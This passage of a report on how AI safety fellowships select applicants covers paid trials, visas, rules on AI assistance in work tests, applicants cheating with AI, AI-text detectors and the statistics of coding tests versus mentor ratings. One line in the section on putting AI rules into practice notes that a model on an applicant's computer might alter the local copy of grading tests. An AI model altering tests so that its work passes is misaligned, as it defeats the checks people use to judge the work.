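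Courts decide whether a trialist is a contractor or an employee by looking at how the two sides work together, whatever the organisation calls the trialist. California, where METR, FAR.AI and ARC all have offices, generally presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut this, the organisation has to show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. A research organisation that gives a trialist research to do will find this hard unless an exemption applies.

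In the UK, the minimum wage covers "workers", a wider category than employees. Under government guidance, a trial longer than one day is likely to require payment in all but exceptional cases. Other factors in the guidance are whether the trial is longer than the employer needs to test the person and whether the employer benefits from the work. An organisation should take legal advice before it offers an unpaid trial.

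Fellowships sometimes give grants instead. MATS has described its stipends as private grants for independent research and an educational seminar, paid by a separate non-profit, AI Safety Support. A grant is easier to justify when people work on their own projects, as in Nanda's sprint, than when they do an employer's work.

Visa restrictions can make a paid trial impossible. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's applicants, and 30% of the 58 who did best on its work tests, said they would need a visa to work in the US. Business visitors and people on the visa waiver programme can't take ordinary jobs there. Students and holders of employer-sponsored visas often can't work for a second organisation without further permission. METR doesn't say how it treats candidates it can't legally pay.

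MATS used to tell fellows from abroad to enter the US on a business visa or the visa waiver. It now provides J-1 exchange visas, but J-1 holders can't participate part-time, and MATS offers no visa support for its London office. Holding the trial online, as Nanda does, removes the need to travel, but it doesn't help someone whose visa limits paid work in the country where they live.

Many people can't leave a job for a trial. They could use holiday for METR's two-day trial, and possibly for Nanda's two full-time weeks, although he warns that people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time for them. Most events in those two weeks take place between 5pm and 8pm UK time, which is convenient for Europeans after work but inconvenient for people in Asia. Most people would have to resign to do a three-month trial. Open Philanthropy hired 4 of the 12 people who took that risk.

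FAR.AI says it may be able to find other ways to test people who aren't available for a trial. One option is a small project over four weekends, with the same hourly pay and a mentor's comments after each weekend. The programme can still see how someone responds to feedback, and it can mark the final write-up on the same scale as everyone else's.

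## Setting rules for AI assistance

Applicants can now give many short tasks to an AI model and submit its answer. When a model can finish a task in the time allowed, the score no longer separates applicants by the skill the designer wanted to measure. A programme therefore needs a rule on AI assistance for each work test, and the rule changes what the score measures.

Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026) describes the take-home task he designed for hiring Anthropic's performance engineers, who make AI software run faster on specialised chips. Given the same two hours as applicants, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any human had reached in that time, and that person had made heavy use of an earlier Claude model. *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* (April 2026), from Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, describes a new take-home that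 Opus 4.5 almost solved on its first attempt.

Neither task came from a fellowship, but a standard coding assessment like the locker problem is probably easier for a model than Hume's task, because applicants get an exact specification and don't need to find a clever trick. Newer models have also come out since both accounts were written.

### What organisations tell applicants

For its Winter 2027 round, MATS has kept its ban on using language models to write any part of an application, except where a work test or form explicitly permits it. It monitors for their use and may disqualify applicants it catches. The rule leaves some cases open, such as whether asking a model to explain an error message or criticise a finished draft counts as using it to write.

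Nanda takes the opposite view for his own task. In the round that closed in August 2025, he strongly recommended that applicants use language models for coding, writing and anything else, because he wants to know how well they will do research with the tools they would really use. He suggested loading the background documents he gives them into a model. Applicants remain responsible for the quality of their code and prose, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output.

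Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) sets rules for each stage. Candidates write the first draft of their application themselves, then may use Claude to refine it and to prepare for interviews. They complete take-home tasks and live interviews without it unless Anthropic indicates otherwise. The instructions for Hume's task, one of the exceptions, allow AI tools.

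Other employers also set rules for each stage. The dating app company Bumble states a rule in the brief for each take-home task. In *Our Philosophy*, the code-checking software company Sonar allows AI except where explicitly barred, and asks candidates to explain how they used it and where it fell short. Datadog (2026), a software-monitoring company, warns that candidates who fail to disclose AI use may be disqualified. Since June 2025, the design software company Canva has insisted that candidates use AI in its technical interviews.

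### Forbidding assistance and checking for it

If everyone obeys, a ban on AI lets the score measure what a person can do alone. A fellow who can't write a simple script will struggle to notice when a model has written a bad one. Sonar and Elicit both give some candidates a simple coding exercise without AI, though they allow or expect AI elsewhere. A ban also means applicants don't have to pay for a subscription. The validity of .33 for work samples comes from studies published long before these tools existed, so it applies most directly to unaided work.

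A short test that allows AI may also be a poor measure of how well a candidate would do the job. An engineering manager in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring* said the tools were very good at interview problems that need little context and much worse at daily work. If so, a high score on such a test mostly reflects the tool's ability.

Without an effective check, a ban on AI assistance mainly penalises the people who follow it, and a few rule-breakers can make the test much less useful. Suppose 1,000 people take a coding test with a validity of .33, and the programme passes the top 200. If 100 applicants secretly use a model and get top marks, the other 900 compete for the remaining 100 places, and their chance of passing falls from 20% to 11%. If the rule-breakers are average performers, the gain in average performance from using the test falls from .46 standard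 deviations to .28.

Suspected rule-breakers can score well, as the research-taste exercise at MATS shows. MATS labelled 24 of the 393 takers as having cheated with AI. They averaged 64.2 points, against 64.4 for the 55 people in the top tier, even though MATS chose the top tier for doing well and labelled the 24 for a different reason. According to MATS's score distribution, three quarters of the takers whom streams ranked scored about 60 or less. If MATS had placed all 24 in the top tier, they would have made up 30% of it.

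Streams ranked only 3 of the 24, whereas they would have ranked about 11 at the top tier's rate. MATS concludes that streams discounted the scores when there was evidence of misuse. That is plausible, but the 24 applications could also have been weaker in other ways. Either way, the figures show that a high mark on a written test is weak evidence of an applicant's own judgement unless someone checks who did the work.

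Some applicants may have been wrongly labelled as cheaters. MATS doesn't explain how it decided who had cheated, and a marker's suspicion is much weaker evidence than a recording or an admission. If markers looked hardest at the best answers, that would also raise the average score of the group they flagged.

Even a fairly accurate check for cheating makes mistakes when most people are honest. Suppose 20 of the 393 test takers cheated, and a check caught 16 of them, let the other four keep their scores, and wrongly flagged 2% of the 373 honest takers, or about 7 people. It would flag about 23 people in all, close to the number MATS labelled, and about 30% of them would be honest.

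Software that detects AI text has the same problem. MATS ran the written answers in its Summer 2026 application forms through Pangram, a detector that scores each answer from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one answer scoring 0.9 or more. The share ranged from 7% for one writing sample to 51% for a question on technical governance.

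MATS warns that a high detector score is an estimate and "not a confession". Non-native English speakers may get high scores after using ChatGPT or Grammarly only for editing. Disqualifying everyone above .9 would have removed more than a third of the pool, including an unknown number of such people. A programme can reasonably use a detector to decide whose work to look at more closely, but it shouldn't reject anyone on its result alone.

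### Allowing assistance and raising the difficulty

Fellows on an empirical project will probably use AI tools every day, so a test that allows them is closer to the real work. Allowing them also leaves no ban to enforce and doesn't put honest applicants at a disadvantage. The score then measures how well a person and a model work together, including whether the person chooses a sensible approach, notices mistakes and knows when to take over.

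It is difficult to design a task that leaves something for the person to do. Hume has had to redesign his take-home test twice. In the original version, candidates made a slow program for a simulated chip run as fast as they could. More than 1,000 people completed the take-home, and it helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers, some straight from undergraduate degrees.

| Version | Time limit | Task | Result with Claude |
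|---|---|---|---|
| First, from early 2024 | 4 hours | Fix a bug, then speed up a program on a simulated chip | In 2025, Opus 4 beat almost all humans |
| Second, 2025 | 2 hours | Similar problem, starting where Opus 4 began to struggle | Opus 4.5 matched the best human |
| Rejected draft | Not stated | Rearrange data in the chip's memory without causing delays | Opus 4.5 solved it when given longer to think |
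| Third, in use in January 2026 | Not stated | Puzzles using a tiny, unusual set of programming instructions | Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume first tried |

By May 2025, over half of the candidates would have done better by handing the first version of the test entirely to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume found where Opus 4 got stuck on that version and made that the starting point for the second. He also cut the time limit because finding four free hours was delaying candidates by weeks.

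That version lasted several months. Opus 4.5 then reached the pass mark in under an hour and stopped, concluding, as most humans do, that it could go no further. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick it had missed. A candidate who knew a better answer existed could therefore have got a much better result from the model with one sentence.

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and people on his team still do important work alongside AI. Others suggested passing only candidates who clearly beat Claude working alone. He worried that because people usually spend half of the two hours reading the problem, they would always be behind the model, and their best strategy might be to sit back and watch it.

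The current puzzles work because they are unlike the problems in Claude's training data. Hume also leaves out debugging tools, so candidates have to judge whether it is worth building their own. The test is less realistic as a result. In personnel psychology terms, it has moved from a sample of the job towards a sign of general problem-solving ability. Hume reports that early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, but he gives no figures, and he doesn't know how long the puzzles will keep working.

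A fellowship would find this hard to copy, because few mentors can spend weeks designing puzzles and then replace them when a new model appears. A fellowship could instead give applicants more time. In January 2026, the fastest human solution to the original task, written with no time limit, was still clearly faster than anything Claude had produced, even when Claude had many hours of computing. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

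Elicit tries to avoid constantly redesigning its tests by testing skills that depend less on what models can do. Its technical sessions contain more work than anyone can finish, so candidates have to set priorities. One strong candidate spent the first ten minutes reading the specification and planning with an AI agent. They also found a gap in the specification and wrote down an assumption to cover it. They didn't finish everything, but they could explain each choice. Elicit finds it easy to reject candidates who accept every suggestion from the model without reading it.

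Judging research may also be harder for models than writing code. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how often models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Over 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% between human researchers.

This suggests a different format for a taste test, in which applicants choose the better proposal in each of 20 pairs and the programme compares their choices with those of experienced researchers. If the pairs are independent, an applicant who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time would have about an 84% chance of outscoring one who copied Fable 5's choices. Most applicants are less experienced than the researchers in the study, though, and many might do no better than the model. The high marks of the 24 flagged people at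 MATS are compatible with the model's weaker choices if models write persuasive evaluations more easily than they reach the right verdict, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Watching applicants work

A programme can enforce either rule by watching applicants work, in person or through a shared screen. If it bans AI, a supervised test measures what someone can do unaided while being watched. If it allows AI, the observer also sees how the person uses it.

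Remote supervision is imperfect. Elicit has met candidates who used AI in real time to answer screening questions, and others who used AI filters to alter their appearance on video calls. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Tech hiring* describes a company that dismissed an engineer after two weeks, on learning that they had used AI to cheat in a remote interview. Testing in person is more secure but expensive for a fellowship that recruits from many countries.

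Being watched may also lower performance, as it seemed to in the whiteboard experiment by Behroozi and colleagues. An observer who keeps quiet, or records the screen and leaves the room, should reduce it less.

Supervising every candidate through a long task takes too much staff time. Supervising the 87 people who completed the five-hour take-home for the Anthropic and OpenAI stream, one at a time, would have taken 435 hours. A programme could instead let people do the long task alone, then supervise the finalists for half an hour on a similar problem. This would take about 44 hours even if all 87 people took it. A large drop between the two results would be a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove cheating, because some people work badly when someone is watching.

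### Discussing the submission afterwards

In a follow-up discussion, applicants explain and defend work they did in private. This tests whether they understand the work, even if another person or an AI wrote the first draft. It works well with an open research task that allows AI, where the mentor mainly wants to know whether the applicant can reason about the results. In McKelvey Connect's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026), an interviewer at an AI start-up describes letting candidates use any assistant they normally used and also asking for explanations.

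The questions should go beyond the write-up, since a model can prepare an applicant to recite it. Applicant A in the marking example cut a model's working short and checked whether its final answer changed. A mentor could ask why she had the model solve each problem from scratch, what she would have concluded if those answers had matched 20% of the time instead of 50%, and which experiment she would run next. An applicant who relied on a model without understanding the result would probably struggle with the question about the 20% match.

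An applicant can still ask a model to explain the work before the call. For a research task this is less of a problem than it sounds, because anyone who can answer new questions about the material understands it. But the discussion won't show whether the applicant could have had the idea themselves.

Discussions bring back some weaknesses of interviews. Confident speakers may do better than their understanding deserves, and people speaking a second language may do worse. Running the discussion as a structured interview helps. The marker should also mark the write-up before the call, so the applicant's manner doesn't affect those marks.

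### Putting the rule into practice

Whether to allow AI should depend on the skill each test measures. An empirical stream could sensibly combine a short, supervised coding exercise without AI, a longer research task with AI allowed, and a discussion of the research task with the finalists. *Ghosts in the Interview Loop and Avoiding AI Taylorism* (Hatch, 2026) describes a similar shift in emphasis at ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring business, from coding interviews to take-home challenges that test thinking.

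The instructions for each test should specify which uses of AI the programme permits, with examples. People often disagree about whether a ban covers code completion, translation, grammar correction and AI summaries in search results. If the programme allows AI, it should offer every applicant the same tools or the same budget. Otherwise, scores will partly depend on who can afford the best model. Elicit expects to reimburse candidates if their computing costs become large.

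Before each round, the programme should give the task to the strongest model available, with the same time limit as applicants, and mix its answers in with old submissions for blind marking. If the model passes, the programme needs a different task or a different rule. It should repeat this check every round because a new model may have come out since the last one.

A programme that uses software to mark code should run a clean copy of the tests on every submission, since a model working on the applicant's computer might change the copy there. Two days after first uploading Hume's original task to a public repository, Anthropic (2026) added warnings about language models cheating and notes on how to verify a solution.

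A programme should also record suspected misuse separately from the score. In its analysis of earlier rounds, MATS counted a CodeSignal result marked as cheated as 0, although the lowest score on that test is 200. Using a zero this way mixes a judgement about someone's honesty with a measure of their coding, and makes it harder to study either. Before disqualifying anyone, the programme should tell them the evidence and offer a short call in which they can explain their work.

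## Checking whether the scores predicted performance

A programme can check whether its tests work by comparing the scores with what mentors think of the fellows some months later. MATS has published the fullest such check by an AI safety fellowship, and the results are discouraging, especially for its coding test.

### How to run the check

Most of the work has to happen before the fellowship starts.

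1. Choose the criterion in advance and write it down. A programme that waits can pick whichever outcome flatters the test. With six unrelated outcomes to choose from, a worthless test has about a 26% chance of a statistically significant correlation with at least one.
2. Keep the test scores from the people who will judge the fellows.
3. Follow up everyone the programme admits, including people who leave early and people who got in without taking the test.
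4. Keep the scores of rejected applicants too, because they show how strongly the programme selected on the test and therefore how far selection has weakened the correlation.
5. Report an interval around every correlation.

Confidence intervals matter because cohorts are small. With 70 fellows, a correlation of .15 has a 95% interval from about −.09 to +.37, which is consistent with either a useless test or a good one. A programme needs about 350 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .15, and about 115 to have the same chance of detecting one of .26.

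### Coding scores at MATS

Applicants to cohorts 7, 8 and 9 took the same CodeSignal test, so MATS could compare their scores with admission and with the average of the ratings mentors gave each fellow for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, commitment to making AI safe). The correlations are rank correlations, which compare the order of people on the two measures instead of their exact scores. MATS gives no intervals for them, so the intervals in the last column come from the usual approximation.

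| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Of whom admitted | AUC for admission | Rated fellows with a score | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | .71 (.63 to .78) | 57 of 76 | −.11 (−.36 to +.16) |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | .70 (.63 to .76) | 70 of 106 | −.18 (−.40 to +.05) |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | .78 (.74 to .82) | 71 of 93 | +.02 (−.21 to +.25) |

The scores predicted admission fairly well but did not predict mentors' ratings. Pooling the three correlations with mentors' ratings, giving larger cohorts more weight, yields −.09 (interval −.23 to +.05).

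Of the 275 fellows whom mentors rated, 77 had no CodeSignal score, including a third of cohort 8. Some of them may have joined streams that didn't ask for one, and nobody knows whether including all 77 would change the correlation.

Better coders tended to get lower ratings for mission alignment in all three cohorts. The correlations were −.29, −.33 and −.14, which pool to −.25 with an interval from −.38 to −.11. MATS describes the correlations with the four separate ratings as small and inconsistent, which isn't quite right for mission alignment. The most likely explanation for the negative correlation is that mentors will admit an excellent programmer with less interest in AI safety, and a committed applicant with weaker programming, so those who get in tend to be stronger in one quality and weaker in the other.

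There is no reason to expect a coding test to predict commitment. Research execution is a fairer criterion because coding should matter most there. The test's correlations with research execution were −.09, −.08 and −.04. The pooled correlation is −.07 (−.21 to +.07), so the choice of rating makes little difference to the main result.

### How selection can hide a good test

Selection can produce this result even with a good test. Suppose a programme admits the top 12% of applicants, giving equal weight to a coding test with a validity of .33 and to its other information about them, which has a validity of .50. The two are unrelated in the applicant pool.

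Someone with a poor test score gets in only if the rest of their application is excellent, and vice versa. Among fellows, test scores therefore have a correlation of about −.7 with the other evidence. The best coders tend to have the weakest other evidence, so the two effects on performance cancel out. The correlation between test score and performance among fellows is −.02, although the test was no less valid when the programme used it to select them.

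The general formula is

correlation among fellows = (v − r × q × k) ÷ √((1 − r² × k) × (1 − q² × k))

where v is the test's validity among all applicants, r is the correlation between the test score and the overall judgement that decides admission, and q is the validity of that judgement. The last term, k, is the share of the variation in that judgement that selection removes. It is .82 when the programme admits the top 12%. In the example r is .71 and q is .59.

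If the CodeSignal score had counted for half of MATS's decision, its AUC for admission would have been about .87. The actual AUCs were .71, .70 and .78, so MATS relied on the score much less than that. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, these AUCs correspond to correlations between score and decision of about .39, .36 and .54, or .43 on average.

The validity of MATS's admission decisions, q, is unknown, so the table shows results for three values. It uses the average correlation of .43 and the 10.7% of scored applicants who got in over the three cohorts. The middle columns show the validity a decent test should have among fellows. The most relevant starting value is .26, the uncorrected average for work samples. The last column shows the validity among all applicants implied by the pooled −.09.

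| Validity of admission decisions | If the test's true validity is .26 | If it is .33 | Validity implied by MATS's −.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | .17 | .25 | .03 (−.09 to .15) |
| .4 | .14 | .22 | .07 (−.05 to .19) |
| .5 | .10 | .19 | .11 (−.01 to .22) |

Selection therefore explains part of the result. It can turn a weak positive relation into a correlation slightly below zero, and the best estimate of CodeSignal's validity among all applicants is a little above zero. But a test as good as the average work sample should still have shown a correlation of .10 to .25 among fellows, and the upper limit of the interval around MATS's figure is .05. For selection to reduce a validity of .26 to the correlation MATS found, the admission decisions would need a validity above .6, much higher than the .42 for structured interviews, the best single method in Sackett and colleagues' table.

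The calculation treats admission as one judgement with one cut-off, but in these cohorts each stream chose its own fellows. It also assumes that fellows without a coding score resemble the rest, which may not be true. If reviewers rejected most of the applicants whose scores MATS had set to 0 for cheating, those zeros raised the AUC. The true link between score and decision would then be weaker than .43, and selection would explain even less.

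The formula also assumes a straight-line relation between coding skill and performance. If coding matters only up to a point, nearly all the fellows MATS admitted may have been past it. The data would then show no correlation even if people with very low scores would have failed. No correction can recover the relation at low scores, because few people with very low scores got in.

### A smaller case at Yale

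The effective altruism student group at Yale University had the same problem with its introductory fellowship, a discussion programme about how to do the most good. The organisers gave each applicant an interview score and admitted roughly the top 15. They later noticed that a few people they had barely admitted had become extremely engaged. To check whether the scores had predicted engagement, they ranked the fellows by how involved they became, from leading the group down to dropping out.

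In four rounds from spring 2019 to summer 2020, the rank correlations between interview score and engagement were −.23, +.10, +.01 and −.07. The organisers concluded that their scoring hadn't worked. They stopped advising other groups to be selective and planned to accept everyone above a basic standard, guaranteeing a place in a later round to anyone they couldn't fit in.

Several readers objected that the organisers had looked only at people with high scores. One compared this to finding that height barely predicts pay among professional basketball players, which doesn't mean teams should stop choosing tall people. The organisers replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the spring rounds. They also thought it would be pointless to measure the engagement of rejected applicants, since the fellowship itself makes people more engaged and almost nobody they rejected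 came back.

The organisers are right that selection can't explain everything in the spring rounds. They chose fellows mainly by the interview score, so other evidence did little to offset a low one. Selecting on the score alone weakens its correlation with performance but can't reverse it. Admitting 15 of 22 applicants would reduce a correlation of .33 among all applicants to about .23 among fellows. Admitting 15 of 40, as in the summer round, would reduce it to about .19.

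However, the groups were far too small to detect correlations of that size. The organisers' 95% interval for spring 2019 ran from −.75 to +.50. Even if every round had included 17 fellows, the most they ever ranked, the four rounds together would give an interval of about −.30 to +.21. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the interview score was useful.

The organisers argued that they needed evidence to justify an expensive and possibly biased process, and had found none in two years. That is a sensible reason to drop a test, but it doesn't show that the test failed. The MATS result is considerably stronger because it covers about three times as many scored fellows as the Yale group had in all four rounds combined.

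### When the judges have seen the scores

Criterion contamination can make a test look far better than it is, as in Roth, Bobko and McFarland's meta-analysis, where the contaminated results averaged .69. A supervisor who knows that someone did very well on the test may notice their good work and forgive the bad, and a supervisor who gave the test already has an opinion of the person.

The AUCs for admission at MATS almost certainly have this problem. CodeSignal scores were part of the application materials in cohorts 7 to 9, and MATS thinks reviewers probably looked at them. If so, an AUC of .78 partly measures how much weight reviewers gave the score, which makes MATS's "paradox" less puzzling.

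Contamination can't explain why the scores failed to predict mentors' ratings. A mentor who remembered a fellow's high coding score would, if anything, rate that fellow more generously. That would raise the correlation, so the true relation could be weaker than the one MATS found.

The research-taste exercise has only been compared with streams' choices, because the analysis came out before any Summer 2026 fellow had a mentor's rating. Its final score had an AUC of .63 (.57 to .69) for predicting whether at least one stream would rank an applicant. Streams ranked 47% of the people in the top tier, 28% and 21% in the middle two, and 12% in the bottom one.

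The streams seem to have known the results. Many had opted into the exercise, and MATS says streams disregarded high scores when there was evidence of AI misuse, which they could hardly have done without seeing both the scores and the evidence. The steady rise from 12% to 47% could therefore mean that streams trusted the tiers, so it doesn't show that people in the top tier do better research.

The AUC for this test doesn't seem to be inflated by differences between the people who took it and those who didn't, though MATS raises this as a separate concern. People who took the test had higher composite scores (2.68 against 2.25), but MATS calculated the AUC only among them, and their taste scores had almost no relation to their composites.

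The composite did about as well as the taste score among the same 393 people, with an AUC of .62. Using both gave .67, a gain of .045 (interval −.005 to +.095). This and the first part of the exercise on its own, which added .051, are the most promising additions MATS tested. But if a stream reads both scores, the two together will naturally predict its choices better than one would.

Agreement between several measures has the same weakness. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counted how many of five measures each stage 3 applicant was above the median on. The measures were the composite, CodeSignal, the taste exercise, involvement in AI safety, and how closely the applicant's ranking of AI risks matched MATS's preferred answers. Streams ranked 9% of the applicants who were above the median on none and 67% of the 24 who were above it on all five.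 The count predicted ranking about as well as the composite alone, with an AUC of .680 against .678.

Missing scores didn't add to the count, so only people who had taken the taste exercise could reach a count of five. Streams ranked 26% of the people who took it and 11% of those who didn't, so part of the rise from 9% to 67% comes from who took the exercise.

MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports that the correlation between the composite and a stream's own ranking was typically about .20, but above .5 in some streams and below zero in others. The streams that disagreed with the composite may have noticed something it didn't capture, or they may have been choosing more or less arbitrarily. Their fellows' later work would help show which.

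The policy writing test didn't even predict which applicants the streams would rank. The 16 test takers whom streams ranked and the 66 whom they didn't both had a mean score of 3.2 and a median of 3.5. Despite reporting these figures, MATS concludes that ranked applicants scored visibly higher.

People who reached stage 3 by unusual routes provide a small natural experiment. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, on the Summer 2026 round, reports that 14 of Nanda's trainees failed the stage 2 cut but still reached stage 3. Streams ranked 57% of them, compared with 11% of the 118 other people MATS had added to stage 3. This suggests that weeks of observed work can outweigh a weak written application. However, most of the trainees' rankings came from Nanda's own process, so he already knew the people he was judging.

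### The take-home as an outside check

The five-hour take-home from the Anthropic and OpenAI stream gave MATS a measure that didn't come from its own reviewers. MATS compared the take-home scores of the 87 people who completed it with their application scores.

| Score from the application | Correlation with take-home score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering grade | +.15 | −.07 to +.36 |
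| CodeSignal | +.15 | −.08 to +.36 |
| Machine-learning engineering grade | +.05 | −.15 to +.25 |
| Composite | +.05 | −.17 to +.26 |
| Soft skills grade | −.09 | −.29 to +.12 |
| Mathematics grade | −.17 | −.37 to +.05 |

CodeSignal predicted take-home scores slightly better than the composite did, as expected, since CodeSignal and the take-home both involve programming. Every interval includes zero, and all but those for soft skills and mathematics also include .25. The 87 people had already passed the composite's cut and then the stream's own review. If the composite correlated .30 with take-home scores among all 1,683 empirical applicants, the first cut alone would lower the correlation to about .17, which is well inside the interval.

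The negative figure for mathematics is probably another effect of selection. Someone with a modest engineering record could reach the take-home because of their strong maths, which wouldn't help them on a research-engineering task. With so many correlations and so few people, it could also be chance.

MATS calls this its cleanest external check. But the take-home is itself a selection test, and no one has compared its scores with how the people who took it perform as researchers. A low correlation between two tests can mean that either one is poor, or that they measure different useful things.

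### What the whole application predicted

Scores that predict little individually might predict more together. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined them in a regression, which weights each score to fit the mentors' ratings as closely as possible. R², the share of the variation in ratings that the regression accounts for, was .08 in cohort 7, .34 in cohort 8 and .26 in cohort 9.

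MATS summarises this as "at most ~25%", which doesn't fit two of its three figures. Even the raw figures are too high, because R² rises whenever an analyst adds a measure, useful or not. For cohort 7, the formula used five measures: the coding score, level of education, and counts of skills at three levels of experience. For the later cohorts it used nine, adding human reviewers' grades for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. The table compares each R² with the average that the same number of random measures would produce, then gives the R² after the standard adjustment for the number of measures.

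| Cohort | Fellows | Measures | R² | R² from random measures | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 5 | .08 | .09 | −.01 |
| 8 | 67 | 9 | .34 | .14 | .23 |
| 9 | 55 | 9 | .26 | .17 | .12 |

After the adjustment, MATS's summary is about right, though for a reason MATS doesn't give. The application did not measurably predict performance in cohort 7, but it predicted performance moderately well in cohort 8. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives sample sizes of 37, 58 and 55 for what seems to be the same analysis.

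Most of the predictive value seems to come from the human reviewers. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the reviewers' four grades alone predicted mentors' ratings with an R² of .16 among 86 fellows in cohort 8 and .18 among 59 in cohort 9. Adjusting for the number of measures gives about .12 for both cohorts, equivalent to a correlation of .35. A language model's counts of each applicant's skills had an R² of only .05 and .06, little more than random measures would have.

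That .35 is surprisingly high for a group that had already passed selection. It would make a careful reading of the application at least as useful as an average work sample. However, MATS describes selection for cohort 8 as fully decentralised and doesn't say when reviewers gave that cohort its central grades. If they graded after the fellowship, they might have known how some fellows had done. It is also unclear whether mentors had seen the grades for cohort 9.

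MATS concludes that its rubric can at best identify people unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the strongest applicants is largely guesswork. The conclusion about ranking fits the data. It is plausible that the rubric can identify people unlikely to succeed, but this is untested because applicants near the bottom of the pool didn't get in and mentors never rated them.

### How much the ratings can tell

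Some of these weak results may be the fault of the ratings themselves.

The four mentor ratings tend to rise and fall together. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% of the variation in the ratings in cohorts 6 to 9, respectively. If the ratings were unrelated, it would account for 25%. MATS attributes this to the *halo effect*, in which a judge's general impression of someone affects their view of each of that person's qualities.

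A halo effect could explain this, but good researchers may really be better on all four qualities. To tell the two apart, a programme could have a second person rate one quality without knowing the mentor's ratings, for example by reading the fellow's code. If that rating still correlated strongly with the mentor's ratings of the other three, a halo effect in the mentor's ratings couldn't be the whole explanation.

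MATS goes too far when it says that predicting the average is essentially the same as predicting any one rating. A second factor accounted for 21–23% of the variation in every cohort, and CodeSignal's correlation with research execution was clearly different from its correlation with mission alignment.

Mentors also differ in severity, so one may give a 7 to work that another would rate 8.5. If severity accounted for a quarter of the variance in ratings and was unrelated to coding scores, a correlation of .26 would fall to about .23. If the streams that recruit the best programmers also have the harshest mentors, the correlation could turn negative even though no fellow performed badly.

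The usual way to correct for some mentors rating more generously than others is to compare each fellow with others rated by the same mentor. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so most mentors have too few fellows for this. It is easier to send every mentor the same three short descriptions of imaginary fellows to rate. If one mentor gives them 6, 7 and 8 and another gives 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5, the programme can subtract 1.5 from the second mentor's ratings before comparing the two mentors' fellows.

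Most ratings also fall within a narrow range. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the average rating in each of cohorts 6 to 9 was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and half of the ratings in cohort 8 were between 6.6 and 7.8. MATS takes the stable averages as a sign that changing the selection process does little. But mentors may rate each fellow against the other fellows they have known, in which case the average would barely move if every fellow improved by the same amount.

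MATS has two other measures of performance: mentors' ratings, and reviewers' marks for a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. Neither settles whether the scores predicted performance. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the marks had correlations of +.23, +.11 and +.06 with mentors' ratings in cohorts 7, 8 and 9, and close to zero with later publications. The marks and ratings hardly agreed, even though they judged the same people in the same few months. The marks may reflect something that mentors don't value, such as how much a project would reduce AI risk, or one of the two measures may be mostly noise. In either case, no test could predict both the marks and the ratings well.

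The last criterion is whether a fellow published afterwards. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of .72 to .78. These look much better than anything the ratings produced, but MATS fitted and tested the formulas behind them on the same people. In cohort 8 that was only 21 people, 10 of whom had published, and the interval around the AUC runs from .56 to .97. With so few people and so many measures, a formula can fit the existing data well but predict poorly for new fellows.

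Publication is also slow. MATS had recorded a paper for 62% of the cohort 6 fellows, who had had two years to publish, and 14% of the cohort 9 fellows, who had had about six months. A programme that uses publications to measure performance should count them over the same period for everyone, such as the first 18 months after the fellowship. It should also expect people who arrived with a publication record to do better on this measure. Of the human grades, the one for publication record contributed most to these formulas in cohorts 8 and 9.

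### Whether MATS should drop the coding test

The analysis of 10 May recommends two changes, and the milder one, giving CodeSignal less weight, is well supported. Data from three cohorts show no sign that higher scores go with better ratings, and correcting for selection raises the estimate only to between .03 and .11. In regressions that included the other application measures, the score's weight was small or negative. A programme would need much better evidence that the scores predict performance to justify rejecting good researchers for mediocre coding scores.

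Dropping the test altogether is harder to justify from these data, because they provide little evidence about very weak programmers. A low pass mark that removes only people who can barely write a working program might still prevent some failed fellowships. MATS allows for this, saying that anyone who keeps a coding test should justify it by something other than mentors' ratings. One such justification would be that fellows waste fewer weeks on broken experiments, which a programme could measure by asking mentors how often coding held a project back.

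The result also concerns only one commercial test, which lasted 90 minutes. For the custom version in Summer 2026, MATS could check the score only against the streams' choices, which it predicted weakly (AUC of .61). A longer assessment in which applicants build and debug a machine-learning experiment would be closer to the work, and could predict performance better or worse.

A coding test may be more useful for some streams than others. MATS found that streams working on AI control and oversight, which study how to supervise AI systems that might misbehave, favoured applicants with strong software engineering skills, whereas interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills. MATS hasn't tested whether these mentors' preferences are right. Still, a near-zero correlation between test scores and performance across all streams could hide a positive one in control and oversight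 and a negative one in interpretability.

MATS doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the advice about CodeSignal, but it has kept a coding assessment for Winter 2027. The analysis aimed to inform selection for the Autumn 2026 cohort, which started on 28 September and finishes on 4 December. The Summer 2026 fellows should already have finished their main programme, and MATS could use their mentors' ratings to compare the composite score with performance for the first time.

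## What the tests cost applicants, and when they are worth it

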